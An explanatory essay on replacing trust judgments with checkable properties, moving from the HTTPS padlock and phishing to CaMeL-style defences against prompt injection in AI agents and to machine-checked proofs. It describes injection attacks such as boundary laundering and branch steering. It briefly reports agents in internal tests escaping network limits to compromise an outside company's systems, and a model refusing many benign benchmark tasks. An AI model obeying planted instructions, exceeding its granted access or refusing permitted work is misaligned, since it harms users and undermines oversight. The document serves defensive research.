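# Replacing trust judgments with checkable properties in AI safety: where the substitution holds and where it fails

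## What it means to check a property instead of judging trust

People who use, buy or regulate AI systems want to know whether they can trust them. No procedure tests that directly, so engineers and regulators test narrower properties, such as whether a file carries a valid signature, whether a program can reach the internet, or whether a model failed at a dangerous task. They then treat the results as evidence of whether the system can be trusted. Computer security has worked this way for decades, and much of AI safety now does too. The results sometimes support the conclusions people draw from them and sometimes don't, for much the same reasons whether the thing being tested is a website, a photograph or a language model.

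*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) paraphrases the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust. To trust someone is to think it probable enough that they will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, that we would consider cooperating with them. On this definition, trust is hard to test because it is a forecast, and much of the conduct it covers lies in situations that have not come up yet. Trust also depends on who is trusting and for what purpose, since someone may happily let a program manage their calendar but not their bank account. Finally, anyone who gains from being trusted has a reason to behave well during a test and may lose that reason when it ends.

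### The parts of a substitution

When someone buys a sealed bottle of pills, the trust question is whether the pills are safe to swallow. The checkable property is that the seal is intact. A linking assumption connects the two: the factory put the right pills in, and nobody can get at them afterwards without tearing the seal. The check also relies on a trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the check to be reliable. Here that is the sealing machine, the glue and the buyer's eyesight. There may also be an adversary, someone who profits when bad pills pass for good ones. In that case the linking assumption has to hold not only against accidents but also against a person who knows what the check is and can plan around it.

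In the computing term "trusted base", the word "trusted" is slightly misleading. It means that people rely on the thing, whether or not it deserves their trust. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the code and data that must stay out of an attacker's reach for the rest of the system to be safe.

A substitution can fail in five ways.

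| Failure | What happens | With the pill bottle |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | The check reports the property, but the property does not hold | Someone opened the bottle and glued the seal back so neatly that it looks whole |
| Gap | The property holds, and the answer to the trust question is still no | The seal is whole, but the factory put in the wrong pills |
| Bypass | The harm takes a route that the check does not cover | The poison is in the glass of water |
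| Erosion under pressure | People optimise against the check, and its link to the trust question weakens | Counterfeiters notice that buyers look for seals, and buy a sealing machine |
| Misreading | People take the property for the answer to the trust question | The buyer sees a whole seal and gives the pills no further thought |

Better engineering can often fix a false pass, which is a fault in the trusted base, but no improvement to the seal will fix a gap.

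### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Much of the checking in the digital cases relies on three cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. Anyone who kept the hash of a document can therefore tell later whether even one character has changed, but not whether the document is true.

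A digital signature also links a message to a signer, which can be a person or a machine. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a number from the private key and the hash of the message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the number fits that message and no other. A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content, as long as the key stayed private.

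The remaining question is whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, which on the web is a domain such as example.com. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue these statements. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) explains that they must first verify that the applicant controls the domain. For the cheapest grade, the domain-validated certificate, the authority verifies nothing else about the applicant.

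### The browser's padlock

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. For almost thirty years, browsers showed a small padlock beside the address of a page loaded over HTTPS. The padlock meant that the server had a valid certificate for the domain in the address bar and that nobody between the server and the browser could read or alter the traffic. Google's description of the icon, quoted by Chrome Unboxed, covers only these two properties.

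That design protects against eavesdroppers on the network, but shoppers were worried about dishonest sellers. A fraudster who registers a lookalike of a bank's address does control that address, so the certificate is correct, and the victim's password is encrypted on its way to the thief. This is phishing, the theft of passwords and card details through imitation sites. A phishing site with a valid certificate is a clear example of the gap between the property being checked and the trustworthiness shoppers care about.

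The padlock has failed in the other ways too. In 2011 intruders compromised a Dutch certificate authority, and attackers then used certificates that it should never have issued to intercept traffic to Google in Iran. Browsers accepted fake Google servers as genuine, which is a false pass. (heise online's *Photo news* reported the same kind of failure in a Nikon camera, whose firmware signed photographs that the camera had not taken.) A less visible bypass lasted much longer. Some links open with an unencrypted request and immediately redirect to an encrypted page. An attacker can hijack the first request, and Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) point out in *HTTPS by default* that users had no chance to notice it.

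The best evidence that people misread the padlock comes from Google staff. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar web shop and later asked them what the padlock meant. Only 11% chose connection security alone, while 74% chose "The website is secure" and 51% thought the icon made it safe to enter data. The padlock also seemed to affect what people would do. Of those who saw the shop with a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with the order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary browsing, because survey questions about security make people think about it. Even when prompted, only 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it.

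Phishers acted as if HTTPS mattered. The share of phishing sites using it rose from under 3% in the third quarter of 2016 to almost a quarter a year later, according to counts by the security firm PhishLabs in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017*, published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. The share was almost three-quarters by the end of 2019, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019*, and stopped rising at 83%, the figure in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021). In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) described suspected phishing sites that were still getting certificates from legitimate authorities.

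In early 2021, 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites were domain-validated, the kind that is often free. PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also has to establish who the applicant is, and all 11 were legitimate sites that someone had hacked. The stricter check did resist imitation, but it didn't ensure that a site was safe. Kim and colleagues tested enforcement by posing as phishers, obtaining certificates and reporting them to the authorities that had issued them. Industry rules require authorities to revoke misused certificates, but they rarely did.

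Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would drop the lock icon, in a Chromium Blog post titled *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). From about September of that year, desktop Chrome showed a neutral symbol of two sliders instead, chosen partly because it "does not imply 'trustworthy'" (quoted in Helme, *It's been a really long time coming*). Chrome still checked whether pages used HTTPS, and by then nearly all of them did. The HTTPS share of page visits in Chrome had risen from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked users for permission before making an insecure connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026). Chrome now flags pages that fail the check instead of marking those that pass, which suits a property that almost every page has.

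### What cheap imitation does to a check

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much damage the phishers did. Suppose that 10% of sites are bad, and that 99% of good sites pass some check. The share of bad sites among those that pass is

(bad sites that pass) ÷ (bad sites that pass + good sites that pass).

If bad sites find the check hard to satisfy and only 5% of them pass, the chance that a passing site is bad is (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.005 ÷ 0.896, or 0.56%. Seeing a pass therefore lowers the visitor's risk from one in ten to about one in 180. If imitation becomes easy and 95% of bad sites pass, the chance is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.891), or 9.6%, barely below the 10% the visitor started with.

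The check works as well in the second case as in the first. Good sites still pass 99% of the time, and every site that passes may really have the property being checked. But the pass rate for bad sites rose from 5% to 95%, so the ratio of the good sites' pass rate to the bad sites' fell from about 20 (0.99 ÷ 0.05) to 1.04 (0.99 ÷ 0.95). When that ratio is close to 1, a pass is almost no evidence that a site is good, however sound the cryptography.

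The real numbers for the padlock look much more like the second case. It appears on 95% of ordinary page visits and 83% of phishing sites, a ratio of about 1.1. That ratio is rough, since one figure counts visits and the other counts sites, and it also depends on which honest sites are used for comparison. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) found certificates for 88% of popular Danish domains, 43% of little-visited ones and 35% of phishing ones. Their database was incomplete, so the percentages themselves mean little, but the pattern shows that a certificate separates phishing sites from popular sites fairly well and from obscure honest ones hardly at all. An unfamiliar shop is usually an obscure one. None of the other certificate and domain features they tried was reliable by itself.

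Raising the technical standard would not obviously help. *Characterizing the Trust Dilemma* (Lindkvist, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared encryption quality across kinds of site and found phishing domains among the best, with the highest use of recommended ciphers and of the newest protocol version. The study included only phishing sites that used HTTPS, which makes the group look somewhat better than it is. Still, a browser that required better encryption as a sign of honesty would have rejected many honest sites before phishing ones.

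### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by this name. In each, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only see a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

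In the regressional form, M is G plus random noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, selection reaches values where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher alters the marks and the pupils learn nothing. The adversarial form requires a second party who has different aims and knows what the regulator measures.

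Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of this last case. The regulator's measure is M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is whatever raises the score without serving the goal. The other party promotes cases in which X is high and its own aim is also well served. When the regulator selects for high M, it picks those cases along with the good ones, and so helps advance the other party's aim. For the padlock, X is the free, automated certificate application, which works equally well for honest and dishonest applicants.

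*Embedded Agency* treats regressional error, or plain noise, as the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it. But that correction needs a stable error rate. The 5% in the arithmetic above describes past attackers, and once people rely on the check, attackers have a reason to change that rate. Someone who measured the padlock in 2016 would have found it an excellent sign of honesty, but would have been badly wrong to rely on that measurement three years later.

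El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. The padlock is not quite the kind of optimisation problem they study, but there is some evidence that it did harm. In an earlier experiment cited by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, more people entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser displayed signs of HTTPS.

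Pressure from attackers explains only part of the decline. PhishLabs' analyst attributed part of the early rise to the general spread of HTTPS. Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) studied phishing on free hosting platforms and found that many certificate features that seem to indicate phishing actually reflect the hosting provider. A phisher on a platform that handles certificates for its customers may get the padlock without thinking about it, so a check can lose its value simply because the property has become common.

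### Verifiable claims and agents

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) was an early attempt to build a programme for AI around this idea. Written by several dozen people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, the report observed that developers had published many ethical principles but outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed them. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. This is a looser standard than verification in mathematics, which aims at proof.

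The report's sample claims differ in how easily they can be checked. An auditor with access to the records could test "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but judging "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is close to judging trust itself. The report recommends ways to make claims easier to check, including outside audits, logs of what a system did, and secure hardware. Two substitutions developed since then use signatures directly, in cameras that sign photographs and in chips that sign a record of the software they have loaded. The report also notes that some important claims cannot be verified, and that making verifiable claims is only part of being trustworthy.

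Since then, the systems have changed, and so has the question of whether to trust them. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model repeatedly calls programs to read pages, send messages or run code until it determines that the task is done. The standard security design for untrusted software of this sort uses a reference monitor, a small component that compares every request with a written policy and approves or refuses it. The monitor must check every request because a single unchecked path would let the software bypass the policy. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation.

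The design runs into trouble with agents because the model itself becomes part of the trusted base, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. The system relies on the model to tell its user's instructions from text that a stranger planted on a web page. An ordinary monitor gives the same verdict on the same request every time, whereas a model gives the right verdict with some probability. If it refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker looks for the remaining 1% and uses it repeatedly. Training raises the refusal rate, but attackers can still search for the requests that get through. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that fifty years of computer security have shown that making one program more robust is not enough to secure a system. They prefer fixed rules that sit outside the model and hold whatever it outputs.

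## Tracking where an agent's data came from: the CaMeL design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind, describes a design that puts fixed rules of this kind around a language model. The design, called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), defends agents against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants an instruction in text that a model will read. Agents mostly face the indirect form, where the instruction is in an email, web page or document that the agent opens while working for a user. If the agent obeys, the attacker can use whatever access the user gave it.

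Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why models follow instructions planted in a web page. A model receives the user's request and the web page as a single stream of tokens, or fragments of text. The markers that show who wrote which part are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. The model therefore has to infer which sentences are instructions from content that the attacker partly controls.

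CaMeL's designers assumed that the model might obey anything it reads, so their system does not rely on the model to resist malicious text. It checks two narrower properties instead: that untrusted data cannot choose an action, and that data cannot reach a forbidden recipient. This substitution assumes that injected text does its harm by violating one of those properties. The trusted base includes the software that tracks the data, the policies it applies and the user's own request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, consider the user's request a weak point, because attackers can trick employees into giving an agent a prompt that someone else wrote.

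### Two models instead of one

CaMeL grew out of an idea by the programmer Simon Willison. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The two models communicate through a controller, an ordinary program that stores the text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

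Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name. The privileged model then requests a summary of the email, referring to it only by that name. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary under a second name and reports that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show the summary to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

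Willison allowed one exception, which is that the controller may pass on an answer from a short fixed list, such as a category, because it can confirm that the answer is on the list. He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

The DeepMind paper also found that an attacker could misdirect an agent without changing its plan, and Willison (2025) accepted this in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model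 has to find the address in the notes, and someone who can write in them could make it return a different one. The agent would then follow the plan and send the document to a stranger.

### One request, step by step

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
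name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before any software opens the notes. An interpreter then runs the program line by line and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, a source label that records where a value came from and a reader label that records who may see it. Anything the program computes from a value inherits its labels, so `address` carries the label of the notes.

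Each tool has a policy, a small Python function that the interpreter runs before every call. The function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for email might require either that the recipient's address came from the user or that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Bob's address came from the notes, so it fails the first condition. If he already has access to the document, the second condition is met and the email is sent. If someone has changed the address in the notes to a stranger's, both conditions fail, and the interpreter stops the call or prompts the user without having to assess whether the notes look suspicious.

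The same policy also interferes with honest requests. Bob may well have asked for the document because he has no access to it. The labels on his address then look just like those on a stranger's, and the user has to step in.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and 629 test cases that combine a task with an attacker's instruction planted in the task's data. Researchers report attack success (the share of those cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) and utility (the share of tasks the agent completes).

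Tallam and Miller reported in July 2025 that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The original evaluation counted two planted instructions as successful attacks, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In the first case, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had rewritten. In the second, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's search for certain strings wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

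In later tests, CaMeL was similarly secure but completed fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on the whole benchmark and recorded no successful attacks in 629 cases, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack. That paper's own system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. Nikolaou and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. These results show that 67% shouldn't be expected from every installation, but not that the design got worse, because the tests used different models and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test software. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, because the model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent writes a short tool call.

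Garby and colleagues measured how much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comes from its policies. On the benchmark's banking tasks, using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. They also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what would stop the attack. In 97, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program in advance is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test the labels and policies, so a score of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence that the policies work than it appears.

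Even with the policies off, attackers succeeded in only 5 of the 622 runs that finished. In two of those five, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then pick any action, although the program never changed.

Some of the lost utility seems recoverable. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter with machine-checked guarantees, and let its planning model declare in advance that a specific piece of untrusted data may feed a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its rules always on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, and in both the agent made a payment described in a rewritten file. Without such declarations, the agent blocks that attack but also fails legitimate tasks of the same kind.

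### Where the labels go wrong

The policy checks are reliable only if the labels they use are correct. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's interpreter gives a value the wrong label, so the check passes when it should fail.

One fault is that the interpreter misses information leaked by steps the program skips, because it updates labels only as lines run. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a secret condition is true. If the value stays the same, an observer can infer that the condition was false, but the interpreter still labels the value "public". Researchers on information flow have known about this problem for decades.

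Another fault is in the ordinary Python code that starts a new attempt when a program fails. This code runs outside the interpreter, and the labels do not cover it. Whether a policy stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Most systems of this kind tolerate one such leak, but here repeated attempts can reveal more. This breaks the assumption that tracking reaches every part of the system that handles the data. Garby and colleagues also noticed that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make it count as trusted.

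The benchmark results provide little evidence about these faults, because AgentDojo predates CaMeL and its attacks do not target the interpreter. Tallam and Miller list other indirect signals that the labels do not capture, such as how long a program takes or how often it repeats a step.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands parts of a job to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) found that running CaMeL in each agent does not make such a system secure.

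Their argument uses a property called control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, for any results the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may select among the plan's branches but may not add a new one. A single CaMeL agent has this property even without any policies on its tools.

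Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a group of three connected CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. They asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarising some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. A database agent fetched the records and the orchestrator had them summarised. Both kept to the plans they would have followed without the attack. The orchestrator then put the summary into a sentence addressed to the third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole sentence as a trusted request and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

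The system lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. The summary was labeled "untrusted" inside the orchestrator, but the label was lost when the summary passed to the next agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that a system arranged as a tree, where every agent but the first has exactly one parent, lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent and at least one tool whose output is untrusted. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough for some request to make them call one tool and pass the result to another. If an agent with an untrusted tool has another agent below it, some request will make it put the tool's output into that agent's instructions. If it has only a parent, the parent can call it once and put its answer into a second call. Either way, an agent plans from untrusted text, which violates control-flow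 integrity.

The theorem proves that at least one request creates the vulnerability, but an ordinary request may not. Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that depend on taking over a particular agent's plan. One known attack of this kind, on a database agent, failed in all five trials.

In the repaired protocol, multi-CaMeL, agents send each other instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions but gets only variable names for the data. The interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on tool output, and data keeps its labels when it moves between agents. As a result, each agent plans only from trusted text, and these plans combine into one plan for the whole system.

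Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each model and setting. They used no policies, so the results cover only control flow. Attack success averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering.

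| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL / individual / multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack: no CaMeL / individual / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

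Almost all of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also lost most of their usefulness under multi-CaMeL. The newer models lost less. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. Of the tasks it accepted, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, individual CaMeL reduced usefulness by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, individual CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and the repair by another 0.85. Most of the individual figures have a margin of error of several points, so the small differences between the two versions of CaMeL are uncertain.

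Most task failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one. Sometimes an agent also couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for something similar, and the agent above it continued without noticing.

The repair covers only tree-shaped systems, which excludes agents that communicate as peers or share a memory. It does not retry, so it avoids CaMeL's leak through repeated attempts, but it still has CaMeL's problem with skipped steps.

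### What the rules leave out

Control-flow integrity lets untrusted data choose between branches, and for some agents that is enough to cause harm. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it writes a plan with many conditional steps, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports whether each condition holds. A web page that displays a fake banner can therefore steer the agent into a click the plan allows. The researchers named this attack branch steering.

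Policies help less here than with email, because a policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates. The average plan for computer use also has about 40 branches to steer, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, and then built attacks to probe the weaknesses of both. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) also concluded that a trusted plan does not stop untrusted values from steering the branches that the plan permits.

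An agent can also take the requested action with the wrong content. In the example of Bob's document, someone who edits the notes could change the name of the document instead of the address. If Bob has permission to read that other document, every check passes and he gets the wrong file. Similarly, a quarantined model can write a false summary, and the system will deliver it unchanged. In both cases the property holds, but the user is still worse off. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means that no forbidden action takes place, from overall safety, and claim only authorization security for designs like this one.

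CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, so they can forbid an action but cannot easily require one. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that opens a ticket for an incident and must eventually close it. They wrote seven unsafe plans to illustrate such cases, and a simplified version of CaMeL's checks caught one of them. They chose the plans to be hard for CaMeL, so the result shows only that the limit exists.

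Somebody also has to write the policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by Christodorescu, Fernandes and others, examines this problem. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with every request, and so does the right policy. Even a perfectly enforced policy may not match what the user wanted. In one of the paper's cases, the programming agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted a common network command that an attacker could use to send secrets out.

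Good policies are easier to write for agents with a narrow job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules in three benchmarks for such agents, including one for airline customer service. They found that software could enforce 74% of the rules, nearly always with a simple check. One rule forbids cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken, and an agent that knew the rule only from its prompt sometimes broke it. Enforcing the rules in software did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. But 85% of the 80 benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed had no rules precise enough to check, so this result may not hold for a general assistant.

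When the policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the user must approve or reject it. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper also identifies user fatigue as a problem. Users are asked about the cases where the labels don't distinguish an honest request from an attack, so a user who approves everything removes the protection where it matters most. Stricter policies worsen the fatigue because they require more approvals.

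### Rules outside the model or training inside it

The alternative is to train models to ignore planted instructions. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee this. If a model uses content to determine what counts as an instruction, and an attacker writes some of that content, some text will always have a chance of being treated as an instruction. They prove only that this chance is above zero, but a user is much safer if it is one in a billion than if it is one in ten.

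That chance seems to be falling. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so adding multi-CaMeL lowered its utility by 20 points with no security benefit that the benchmark could measure. Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20% on one benchmark. Training also leaves an agent free to change its plan when it learns something new. Architectural defences often remove that freedom. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), for example, covers patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

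A low score on a benchmark can mislead, though, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, and cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attackers who knew how twelve model-based defences worked broke them all, with success rates above 90%.

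The same paper notes that CaMeL and similar systems had also been tested only against fixed attacks. It reports one small test of an adaptive attack on Progent, a different rule-based system, running with a weak model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it is very little evidence, so the case for rules still rests mainly on the argument that an attacker cannot persuade an ordinary program to ignore a rule.

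A more capable model might find a way around the rules instead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, during internal tests, got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software and went on to compromise Hugging Face's systems. The paper attributes this to incomplete mediation, since the service could make requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. That seems right, but such gaps are harder to find in advance than to explain afterwards, and large systems have many shared services where they could occur.

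The paper recommends that developers use both approaches, with models planning and interpreting and independent software authorizing each protected action. The evidence on CaMeL supports this. Stronger models lose less utility under its restrictions, and a quarantined model that resists planted text would produce fewer false summaries, which policies on recipients cannot catch. If the model does follow planted text, the rules still limit which actions the attacker can trigger.

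## Proving limits on an agent's actions

CaMeL's rules protect a user only if the interpreter enforces them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found places where it did not. Testing can find such faults but cannot show that none are left. A mathematical proof can show this because it covers every possible input instead of a sample. Proving a program correct by hand takes so much work that few teams have done it, but language models can now write most of the proof. Someone then has to decide whether to believe it.

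### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, and it doesn't matter who filled it in. Mathematical proofs work the same way when they are written in a formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof assistant such as Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that human authors skip, and then checks the logic mechanically. A small part of the software, the kernel, makes the final check, so accepting the proof requires trusting the kernel but not the proof's author.

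Machine checking lets people accept proofs that nobody has read. While formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude produced checked proofs of 30,300 theorems in eleven days. In October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. According to Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026), experts then spent weeks working out how the proof worked.

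People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is easy for Fermat's theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, humans wrote a single line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. A mathematician can read that line and see that it is right.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released within four hours of each other in November 2026, depend on more definitions. The theorem is about the permanent, a number obtained by multiplying and adding the entries of a square table. The arithmetic needed to compute it for an n × n table grows faster than any fixed power of n, as the blog page *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains. To state this in Lean, someone must define an arithmetic circuit, a computation built from additions and multiplications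 that may reuse intermediate results. If the definition left out the reuse, Lean would accept a proof of a weaker theorem. Lean checked all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof, but a Chinese news article, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out that this check does not establish that the theorem in those lines is the one in the 70-page paper.

A formal proof can be valid and still leave the announced theorem unproved if it proves a different statement. This may already have happened with OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the Lean proof that OpenAI released with it covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Errors in definitions are another risk. *Associativity of Multiplication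 Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) uses its own definitions in its formal proof because its author knew of no standard Lean library for arithmetic circuits. The author inspected these definitions but warned that they could still contain errors. One precaution is to write the definitions twice. For *Ternary polynomial relations and periods of cusp forms* (2026), a tool called Comparator checked the two main theorems against a second, independently specified set of definitions.

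### A small checker for an untrusted solver

Security analyses often end in a negative answer, such as "no attack path exists". The answer comes from a solver, a program that searches through the possible cases. If the solver finds an attack, it can print the attack for anyone to try. But a negative answer comes with nothing to inspect, and a solver that missed an attack because of a bug would give the same answer. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, accepts a negative answer only if the solver also supplies a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a separate checker can follow.

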